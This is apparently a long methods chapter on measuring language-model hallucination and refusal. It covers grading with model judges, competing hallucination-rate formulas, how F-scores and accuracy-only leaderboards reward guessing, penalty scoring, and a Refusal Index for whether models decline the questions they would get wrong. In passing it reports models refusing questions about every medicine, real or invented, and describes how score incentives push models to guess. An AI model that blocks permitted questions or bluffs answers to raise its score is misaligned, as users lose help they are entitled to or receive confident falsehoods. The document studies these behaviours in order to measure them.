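3. Give the question and the response, but not the accepted answers, to a grader. Ask whether the model declines for lack of knowledge, and separately whether it commits to one answer.
4. If the response commits to an answer, give it to the grader again with the accepted answers, and ask whether it is correct.
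5. Put responses that neither decline nor commit in a category of their own.

Bang and colleagues check only whether the chatbot abstains. Their instructions list signs of abstention, such as the chatbot saying that it lacks information, can't verify anything or needs more context. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check separately whether it attempts an answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, they had a grader record abstention and an attempted answer as separate yes-or-no fields, because some responses reject a question and still state a definite value, and a single label would capture only one of the two.

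The published HalluLens instructions for the correctness check give the grader three labels, "correct", "incorrect" and "unverifiable", but then call for a yes or no answer. Anyone who copies them should delete the yes-or-no instruction. Bang and colleagues count "unverifiable" answers as hallucinations because each question has a known answer.

The next table applies both methods to the PopQA question "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?", whose accepted answer is Sarajevo. The responses are invented for illustration.

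| Response | Original PopQA rule | Two-stage grading |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarajevo." | Correct | Correct attempt |
| "I don't know where he was born." | Wrong | Refusal |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it was Mostar." | Wrong | Wrong attempt, hedged |
| "It could be Sarajevo, Mostar, Tuzla or Zagreb." | Correct | No commitment (list) |
| "Not Sarajevo, as people often assume, but Belgrade." | Correct | Wrong attempt |
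| "Somewhere in Bosnia and Herzegovina." | Wrong | No commitment (partial) |

The original rule gives this imaginary model an accuracy of 50%, although only one of the six responses answers the question correctly. It also scores the honest refusal as badly as the wrong guess of Mostar.

The two responses that don't commit to an answer are the hardest to grade. Under SimpleQA Verified's rules, both would be "not attempted". Under the original SimpleQA rules, the list would be incorrect because it includes cities that contradict the gold answer. The difference hardly matters if such lists are rare, but if they are common, the tester should report the error rate both with and without the lists counted as wrong answers.

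Using a language model as the grader also fixes some cases where string matching marks a correct answer wrong. For example, string matching rejects "Bhansali" as the director of the film *Black* if the accepted answers contain only "Sanjay Leela Bhansali". SimpleQA's grading instructions allow for partial names, and accept "Michelle" as the name of Obama's wife because the surname is obvious from the question.

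### Refusals on policy grounds

Lim and colleagues distinguish epistemic abstention, where a model lacks a sufficient basis for an answer, from safety refusal, where it declines a request it treats as harmful or disallowed, even if it could answer. A false refusal rate should count only epistemic abstentions.

Bang and colleagues ran into this problem in a different part of HalluLens, which asks models about animals, plants, bacteria and medicines that do not exist. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models accepted between 70% and 90% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria as real. They scored zero for invented medicines because they declined to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so the score does not show that they could recognize the invented ones. The researchers entered the zero by hand after reading a sample of the responses.

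In an adapted SimpleQA, the same habit would instead make the model seem to know less than it does, because each declined question about a real medicine would look like a false refusal. PopQA could have a similar problem with privacy, since its templates ask about people's parents and religion, which some models may decline to discuss.

A grader can sort refusals by the reason the model gives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested such a grader against human labels. The grader matched the labels on whether the model had complied in 95 of 100 cases, and on the stated reason in 72 of the 77 cases where the model had not complied. That is accurate enough to separate most policy refusals from other refusals.

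A model's stated reason for refusing is not always the real one. It might cite privacy when asked about an obscure person it has never encountered. One way to check is to ask a very easy question on the same topic. If a model won't say what aspirin is for, its refusals on rarer drugs are not evidence of what it knows. Policy refusals should be labeled and reported separately, and not counted as false refusals.

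### How often graders are wrong

Published accuracy figures for these graders are high. Wei and colleagues read 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted responses, and disagreed with the SimpleQA grader about two of the 300. Sun and colleagues agreed with their grader on 98% of 840 answers. Bang and colleagues report 96.67% accuracy for their refusal check and 95.56% for their correctness check, but give no sample size.

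These figures are less reassuring than they look, because Wei and colleagues note that they did not formally study the grader, and another check in their paper came out worse. The grader marked 56 of the third trainer's 1,000 answers as wrong, and 15 of those 56 judgments were mistaken. That is only 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of the apparent errors. The fewer errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may come from the grader.

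Rare refusals are hard to measure for the same reason. On the HalluLens questions generated from Wikipedia, GPT-4o declined 4.13% of the time, but the refusal check was wrong in 3.33% of the cases that Bang and colleagues examined. If most of those mistakes went in one direction, GPT-4o's true refusal rate could be far from 4%.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well graders detect refusals, and they disagree about whether graders label too many responses as refusals or too few. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), GPT-4o was the grader. When it labeled a response a refusal, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 23% of the refusals.

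Three papers from 2026 found the opposite tendency:

- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), the grader found 43 refusals in 100 responses, while most of the human annotators found 33. It had wrongly flagged 13 responses and missed three refusals. The main cause was hedging language. Some responses reasoned at length that the information was insufficient, but still ended with a definite answer.
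- In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the grader and a human annotator agreed on 84% of responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader saw a refusal and the human did not.
- In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the grader differed from the human majority on only four of 200 items, but in all four it saw a refusal that the humans did not. These were tasks for AI agents, not factual questions, so the low error rate may not carry over.

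The difficulty of grading also depends on the labels. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a grader that chose only between "refusal" and "hallucination" matched the human labels on all 200 responses. Agreement was 83.3% in another of the paper's checks.

A grader that mistakes hedged answers for refusals can lower the measured hallucination rate. The grader that counted 43 refusals instead of 33 wrongly flagged 13 answers and missed three refusals. Suppose that 30 of the 67 real attempts were wrong, an error rate of 45%, and that all 13 flagged answers were among those 30, since hedged answers are often wrong. Removing those 13 from the attempts and counting the three missed refusals as wrong answers leaves 20 wrong answers in 57 attempts, or 35%. The reduction would be largest for models that hedge a lot.

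The hand check should therefore cover each grade separately, as Wei and colleagues' did, because a random sample might contain almost no refusals. GPT-4o left only 1.0% of SimpleQA unattempted, or about 43 questions, so a tester can read all of those responses. It also makes sense to read every response that mixes a hedge with an answer. The readers should label responses before they see the grader's labels, and note the direction of each disagreement. If the errors clearly lean in one direction, the tester should revise the grader's instructions, regrade everything and check a fresh sample.

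Human labels are not perfect either. The three annotators in *AgentAbstain* all agreed on 91.5% of the items, even with written guidelines for each kind of case. Two readers who have not agreed beforehand on how to grade lists, partial answers and corrections of the question will probably agree less often.

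## Calculating hallucination rates from correct, wrong and refused answers

Grading produces three counts: correct answers (C), wrong answers (W) and refusals (R). Researchers have divided W by three different totals and called each result a hallucination rate.

- **Error rate among attempts, W/(C+W).** If the model answers, how likely is the answer to be wrong? Bang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate when not refused.
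- **Error rate over all questions, W/(C+W+R).** If a user asks a question, how likely is a wrong answer? Kalai and colleagues call this the rate of hallucination on the OpenAI web page about their paper. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, a study of prompts that make a model assess its knowledge before answering, also uses the name "hallucination rate" for it.
- **Error share of non-correct responses, W/(W+R).** When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of declining? This is the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues also have a grade for partially correct answers, P, so their full formula is W/(P+W+R). SimpleQA has no such grade, which makes P zero.

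### Two models, three rates

Haas and colleagues' 2025 results for two models on SimpleQA Verified show how far apart these rates can be. Both models are now old, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic, not how current models compare. The published results give the share of questions each model attempted and the share it got right. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share it got wrong. The refused share includes every response graded "not attempted". The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the 1,000 questions.

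| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.3% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Refused | 1.1% | 64.5% |
| Error rate among attempts | 44.1% (41.0–47.2) | 45.9% (40.8–51.1) |
| Error rate over all questions | 43.6% (40.6–46.7) | 16.3% (14.1–18.7) |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 97.5% (95.6–98.6) | 20.2% (17.6–23.1) |

Claude and Gemini hallucinate about equally often by the HalluLens formula. Gemini hallucinates 2.7 times as often as Claude by OpenAI's formula and nearly five times as often by the AA-Omniscience formula. All three calculations use the same 2,000 responses.

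The error rate among attempts doesn't reflect how often a model declines. A model that answers one question correctly and refuses the other 999 scores 0%, and the rate is undefined for a model that refuses everything. The rate also depends on which questions a model answers. Claude answered 355 questions and Gemini answered 989, so if Claude mostly declined the harder ones, its error rate is based on an easier set of questions than Gemini's.

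The error rate over all questions is the most relevant to someone worried about false statements reaching users. But a model can lower it by refusing questions it could have answered, and can bring it to zero by refusing everything, so it needs to be reported with the refusal rate. As Şenol points out, the overall error rate equals the share of questions attempted multiplied by the error rate among attempts. For Claude, this is 35.5% × 45.9% = 16.3%. The same formula can be used to convert other published figures. In the HalluLens results, GPT-4o declined 4.13% of the Wikipedia questions and got 45.15% of its attempts wrong, so it was wrong on about 43.3% of all the questions.

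The share of non-correct responses that are wrong rather than refused comes closest to measuring what a model does when it lacks an answer. However, it leaves out lucky guesses, which the grader counts as correct, and it can make a very accurate model look bad. A model that gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and the other ten wrong scores 100%, the same as a model that gets all 1,000 wrong. For accurate models, the rate also depends on very few responses, so grading mistakes can change it a lot.

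Bang and colleagues calculate a separate rate for refusals, R/(C+W+R). They call it the false refusal rate because they assume that the training data contained every answer. If that assumption held for SimpleQA Verified, Claude would have falsely refused up to 64.5% of the questions. The rate could be lower because "not attempted" also covers responses other than refusals for lack of knowledge.

### How precise the rates are

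Each interval in the table depends mainly on the number of responses in the rate's denominator. For a rate r based on n responses, the standard error is approximately

√(r(1 − r)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. (The table uses the Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for rates near 0% or 100%.) Claude's error rate among attempts rests on 355 answers and Gemini's on 989, so Claude's interval is about 1.7 times as wide. A model that declines most questions always has this problem. To measure its error rate as precisely as that of a model that answers everything, the tester needs more questions.

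The two models' error rates among attempts differ by 1.8 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −4 to +8 points for the difference, so the test does not show which model's answers are more reliable. The tester would need roughly 11,000 questions to distinguish a gap this small from chance. The other two rates differ by far more than sampling error could explain.

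These intervals account only for random variation in which questions were sampled. Errors in the gold answers or a biased grader can also shift the rate, and adding questions would not fix that.

### The F-score and its incentive to guess

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number for ranking models on SimpleQA. They used an F-score, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, C/(C+W+R), and the share of attempts that are correct, C/(C+W). A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Here it works out as

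F = 2 / [(C+W+R)/C + (C+W)/C] = 2C / (2C + 2W + R).

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the F-score's denominator as a refusal. Gemini's F-score is 110.6/198.9, or 55.6%, and Claude's is 38.4/135.5, or 28.3%.

The F-score gives some credit for caution, but models with very different error rates can get the same score. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question and gets 30% right, which gives it an F-score of 30%. A model whose attempts are 80% correct gets the same F-score if it answers just 19% of all questions correctly. The first model is wrong on 70% of the questions and the second on about 5%.

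The F-score also rewards guessing. Suppose a model is deciding whether to answer or decline one question, and its chance of being right is q. Let D be the denominator 2C + 2W + R if it declines. If it answers, R falls by one and either C or W rises by one, so the denominator becomes D + 1 whether or not the answer is right. The numerator rises by 2 only if the answer is right. Answering raises the expected F-score when

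(2C + 2q)/(D + 1) > 2C/D, which simplifies to q > C/D.

Since F is 2C/D, this threshold is half the model's current F-score. It is 27.8% for Gemini and 14.2% for Claude, and would reach 50% only for a model with a perfect score. Wei and colleagues correctly warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure, but it also encourages imperfect models to make some guesses they are less sure of.

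A developer who tuned a model to maximize its F-score could easily make it hallucinate more. If Claude had answered the 645 questions it declined and got 20% right, it would have gained 129 correct answers and 516 wrong ones. Its F-score would have risen from 28.3% to 32.1%, while its wrong answers would have more than quadrupled, from 163 to 679.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The penalty rule that Wei and colleagues suggest, which takes off *p* points for each wrong answer, avoids this problem. It gives a total of C − *p*W. The expected score for answering a question is q − *p*(1 − q), which is above zero only when

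q > *p*/(1 + *p*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. The threshold set by the penalty does not depend on the model's performance on other questions, unlike the F-score's threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) traces this threshold rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

For the two example models, the scores per 100 questions are:

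| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55.3 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 11.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | −31.9 | −13.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −75.5 | −29.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −337.1 | −127.5 | 0 |

The order reverses at a penalty *p* of about 1.3, where 55.3 − 43.6*p* equals 19.2 − 16.3*p*. Sampling error alone could place that point anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7.

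The last column complicates the claim that Claude is the better model at high penalties. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy among attempts exceeds the threshold, which is equivalent to *p* < C/W. That limit is 1.27 for Gemini and 1.18 for Claude. Claude overtakes Gemini only at penalties where both scores are negative, and a user facing such a penalty would do better to consult neither. Claude scores higher there because it answers less often, since its attempts were no more accurate than Gemini's.

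Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1 for their main index and acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. Ravikumar calls a similar ranking correct as decision theory but useless as a measure of capability, and recommends publishing scores across a range of penalties along with each model's refusal rate. Readers can then choose a penalty that matches how serious an error would be for them, presumably a higher one for questions about drug doses than for trivia.

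Ravikumar also rescored SimpleQA's original 2024 results. GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which declined three-quarters of the questions. With a penalty of 2, the two models that declined most took the top two places, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth. All eight models had negative scores at both penalties.

Rescoring applies a penalty that the models didn't know about when they answered, so the scores measure how well their default behavior does under that penalty, not how well they could adapt to it.

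### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Scores also matter because developers use them to choose between versions of a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that this is a main reason hallucination persists through the later stages of training. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a refusal always scores 0, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. Refusing is therefore never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know".

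*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations. The paper concludes that adding another hallucination test will achieve little while most influential benchmarks reward guessing.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

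Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because each mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold rule above, solved for the penalty. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and explained them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to existing benchmarks, including coding benchmarks, so that the scores developers already compete on no longer penalize refusals.

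The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls this an "open rubric" and adds an experiment. Four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a method for reducing hallucination. In this method, each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Each cell below shows the average score per question, first without the method and then with it.

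| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

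Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score even though it reduced errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the method raised every score. The gain in the no-penalty column is less impressive than it looks, because there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

The second column matters most for an adapted SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher with the method than without it, even though no prompt mentioned the penalty. A tester can therefore ask the questions neutrally, apply the penalty afterward and still reward appropriate refusals. All four models also adjusted their answers somewhat when the prompt stated the scoring rule. Without the method, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated it. Claude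 Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, which suggests that accuracy under a neutral prompt understates what a cautious model knows.

Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They adjusted when the rule was stated, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

### Objections and alternatives

The experiment shows which behavior each scoring rule rewards, but not that scoring rules made today's models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to decline, without separating them empirically. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with unanswerable ones, and presents this work as a complement to the argument, not a correction. An adapted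 SimpleQA does not separate the causes either, because a high error rate could reflect poor knowledge, a habit of guessing or both.

Another objection is that developers can reduce guessing without changing the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of SimpleQA Verified questions and GPT-5 Mini declined 59.6%, even though most leaderboards at the time gave refusals no credit. Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has helped, but cites the *AbstentionBench* finding that extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though this came from only two pairs of models. The evidence seems to support a modest version of the original argument, that scoring models on accuracy encourages guessing but developers can counteract it.

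It is also unclear whether models can learn to follow a stated confidence target precisely. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with a fixed penalty gives a model a fixed level of caution, which it cannot adjust for users who want more or less. An earlier attempt to train with targets in the prompt did not make models behave differently at different targets. The paper proposes a training method intended to fix this.

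*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids choosing a penalty. It trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore loses far more reward than a wrong answer given with 20%. Stated confidence gives users more information than a refusal, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

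Kalai and colleagues concede that prompts without a stated rule are closer to real use, which supports keeping a neutral prompt for the main result. Some testers instead discourage refusals. The research group Epoch AI gives models the questions from Haas and colleagues with a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. This is reasonable for measuring how much a model knows, but it is a poor basis for a hallucination rate because the prompt tells the model to answer even when it has no idea.

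### The minimum set of figures

For each model and prompt, a tester should report at least:

1. The number of questions, and the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. From these, anyone can calculate all three rates and the F-score. Policy refusals and responses that neither decline nor commit to an answer need their own counts, with a note on which denominators include them.
2. The error rate among attempts, with its confidence interval and the number of attempts.
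3. The error rate over all questions, also with an interval.
4. The refusal rate. It should carry the name "false refusal rate" only if there is reason to think that the training data contained the answers, and only after the removal of policy refusals.
5. The score C − *p*W at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, with zero marked as the score for refusing everything.
6. The exact prompt, including anything it tells the model about declining or about penalties.

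A tester who uses the phrase "hallucination rate" should print the formula next to it.

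## Testing whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong

Claude Opus 4 answered 355 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and got 45.9% of those wrong. A tester can check how well it chose which questions to refuse by making it answer the other 645. If it also gets about 46% of those wrong, its choices were no better than random, but if it gets nearly all of them wrong, it chose well.

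A model can refuse more questions without getting better at refusing the ones it would get wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes this difference with two terms from signal detection theory. The criterion is how much confidence a model needs before it answers. Sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Prompting a model to be cautious raises the criterion, so the model drops its least confident answers. Its error rate on the questions it attempts then falls, even if its sensitivity stays the same.

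### Asking a second time

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-pass test of how well a model's refusals match the questions it would get wrong. In the first pass, the prompt allows the model to refuse. In the second, the tester repeats only the refused questions, with a prompt that requires an answer. Every question then has a graded answer, either voluntary or forced.

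Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 50% of those 700 right. It refuses the other 300, and when forced to answer them, it gets 20% right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Refused, then forced | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All questions | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

If the model had refused 300 questions at random, it would have given up about 123 right answers and avoided 177 wrong ones. Its error rate among attempts would have stayed at 59%, the same as for all 1,000 questions. Its actual refusals gave up 60 right answers and avoided 240 wrong ones, which lowered the rate to 50%. Refusing only questions it would have got wrong would have avoided 300 wrong answers and lowered the rate to 41%. The model therefore achieved about half the improvement possible with 300 refusals.

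### The Refusal Index

The drop from 59% to 50% depends partly on how often the model refuses, so it is a poor basis for comparing two models. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to remove this dependence. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it would get right.

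A single run does not reveal these probabilities, only whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. To estimate the index, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores: X, the model's tendency to refuse it, and Y, its difficulty for the model. After rescaling, the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ. The model refuses if X is above a cutoff a, and its answer is wrong if Y is above a cutoff b. The totals in the table fix the cutoffs:

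a = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and b = Φ⁻¹(1 − m).

Here r is the share of questions refused, m is the share of answers that are wrong once every question has one, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a cutoff on the normal curve. In the example, r is 0.30 and m is 0.59, so a is about 0.52 and b is about −0.23.

If refusals and errors were unrelated, 0.30 × 0.59 = 17.7% of the questions would be both refused and wrong. The actual share is 24%. The estimate of ρ is the correlation that produces this share:

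P(X > a and Y > b) = 0.24, which gives ρ ≈ 0.47.

(Pan and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which gives the same answer for a single table.) A standard formula then converts ρ into a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.45.

Pan and colleagues include a short Python function for computing the index. They describe its first input as accuracy on attempted questions, but the code needs right answers as a share of all questions, which is 0.35 in the example. Entering the accuracy on attempted questions, 0.50, would produce an index close to 1. The function also returns 0 for a model that never refuses, even though there are no refusals to assess.

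The index can be used to calculate the effect of caution alone. Suppose a stricter prompt makes the example model refuse 600 questions while its index stays at 0.45. It would then give about 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones, an error rate of about 40% among attempted questions. A model that refused 300 questions, all of which it would have got wrong, would give 410 right answers but have a slightly higher error rate, about 41%. Judged by error rate alone, the two models would seem equally good at knowing when to answer.

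### How stable the index is

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets: SimpleQA, the Wikipedia questions from HalluLens, and three sets in which the model also receives a document. To vary the refusal rate, they wrote four first-pass prompts that differed in how strongly they encouraged caution and in how many (from none to six) of their ten example questions had "UNANSWERED" as the answer.

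For the five models with detailed published stability results on SimpleQA, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across the four prompts divided by the mean) averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy among attempts and 0.22 for the F-score. On average, then, the prompts changed how often these models refused much more than how well they chose which questions to refuse.

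Gemma-3-12B's index varied the most between runs. Its coefficient of variation was 0.23, and the gap between the most and least cautious runs was 42% of the average index. The model got only about 5% of the questions right, which left few right answers from which to judge its refusals. Its published estimate is also doubtful, because the index of 0.25 falls outside its 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The index was steadier for the other models, although for one Qwen model it varied slightly more than accuracy on attempted questions did.

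Across all 16 models, the index on SimpleQA ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accuracy predicted the index poorly. Qwen3-235B answered the most questions correctly (38%) and had an index of 0.33, while Qwen2.5-72B answered 5% correctly and had an index of 0.49. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how widely models can differ.

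The index is less reliable for ranking models. Pan and colleagues measured how well eight test settings agreed on the order of the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random orders score 0.25. Agreement was 0.47 when models were ranked by the index and 0.87 when they were ranked by plain accuracy. The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be equally precise. Small differences between models' index scores probably mean little.

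The confidence threshold stated in a prompt can also slightly affect how many questions a model answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered a model's answer rate on TriviaQA by two percentage points, even though its training reward had ignored the threshold. This is another reason to compare models only under the same prompt.

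### Is the normal distribution a safe assumption?

Pan and colleagues report that the normal model fitted better on average than three other ways of linking refusals to errors. This is weak evidence for the normal model, because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one number left to fit, and almost any model with one adjustable parameter can match it exactly. The reported differences must come from something else, such as the fitting procedure or negative correlations, which two of the alternatives cannot represent in their usual form.

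The four prompts test the assumption better. If it holds, the four tables from the same model should give roughly the same index, and for most of the five models they did. A tester who doesn't want to rely on the assumption can instead report the error rates for answered and refused questions, which are 50% and 80% in the example. Calculating these rates doesn't involve modeling hidden scores, but both will change if the model becomes more cautious.

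At the temperature Pan and colleagues used (0.7), a model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in the next. This random variation adds noise to the table, which should push the estimated index toward zero.

### Does forcing an answer change the behavior?

The test relies on the forced answer being the one the model would have given if it had not refused. But the second prompt also changes the task. A model may reason longer when it cannot refuse, or it may guess carelessly. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared grades on questions that the same model had answered under two different prompts. The grades matched more than 90% of the time, including when one of the prompts forced an answer.

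The check offers limited reassurance. If a model gets only 5% of its answers right, two unrelated sets of grades will match about 90% of the time because nearly all of them are "wrong". The check also cannot cover refused questions, which matter most, because they have no first-pass answer to compare.

A safer design is to force answers to all the questions, not just the refused ones. The same prompt then produces every answer in the two-by-two table, and the tester can see whether that prompt changes accuracy on questions the model had answered voluntarily. This takes twice as many responses as a normal test but still requires little compute.

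Some models refuse even when told not to. Pan and colleagues grade these responses as wrong, but the model may know the answer, so this grading can overstate how well its refusals match the questions it would get wrong. Evaluators should count repeated refusals separately, as with policy refusals, and exclude them from the index.

With an open-weight model, the tester can keep the original prompt and block the refusal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) prevented their models from producing the words "I don't know", so each model gave its best alternative. This changes less than a new prompt does, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which most commercial services do not offer.

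Forcing a model to answer the questions it refused can show whether its refusals were justified. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model working from retrieved documents was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 11% of those it had refused. Its refusals were clearly better than random, but because the test was not closed-book, they may have reflected poor documents rather than gaps in parametric knowledge.

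### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and error curves

Besides refusing, a model can signal uncertainty by stating its confidence. Wei and colleagues asked models to answer SimpleQA questions with their best guess and a confidence percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more accurate, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Stated percentages are also coarse. Cacioli cites research in which more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

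Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Answers that appeared more often were more likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency roughly equaled the accuracy. This method avoids asking the model to judge itself, but it takes 432,600 responses for the full SimpleQA, compared with about 5,600 for a two-pass test of a model that refuses 30% of the questions.

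Researchers often summarize such scores with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This can mislead as a measure of selection, as an example from Cacioli shows. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 16 percentage points, yet its confidence separates all its wrong answers from its right ones, which Model A's uniform confidence cannot do.

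The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a better measure for this purpose. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 1. When Pan and colleagues sampled each SimpleQA question 100 times and used the share of non-refusals as a confidence score, the resulting AUROC correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index. The Refusal Index, which takes less computation, therefore seems to capture much of what the 100-sample AUROC does.

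All these measures depend on accurate grades. Cacioli compared four small models, measuring each one's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The original scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it didn't recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli fixed this, Mistral 7B fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was.

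With a confidence score for each question, a tester can also remove answers in steps, starting with the least confident, and plot the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of questions still answered. Random refusals produce a flat line, while better selection makes the error rate fall more steeply as answers are removed. The curve shows more than a single index because a model may be good at spotting its worst guesses but poor at ranking the rest.

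Şenol got several points on such a curve by having 11 models rate the information needed for each answer and answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the share of questions answered from 94.5% to 87.6%, and the error rate among attempts from 11.5% to 10.3%. When they had to answer, the same models were right on 69% of the questions they refused at the higher threshold.

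The models chose which questions to refuse better than chance. About 31% of their refusals avoided an error, compared with the 13% expected from random refusals, since the models got 87% of all the questions right when they had to answer. The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it will give up, even when it chooses its refusals well.

### What training to refuse does to the scores

Training a model to refuse questions can greatly reduce hallucination while lowering its benchmark score. In an early example from 2024, Microsoft asked its small model Phi-4 trivia questions several times each, then trained it to refuse those it usually got wrong. The company illustrated the effect on SimpleQA with a hypothetical model that starts with 6% right and 94% wrong, and ends with 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% refused. Its F-score falls from 6% to about 5.7%, even though it gives far fewer wrong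 answers. The refusals are also well targeted, since refusing 94% of the questions at random would have left only about 0.4% right.

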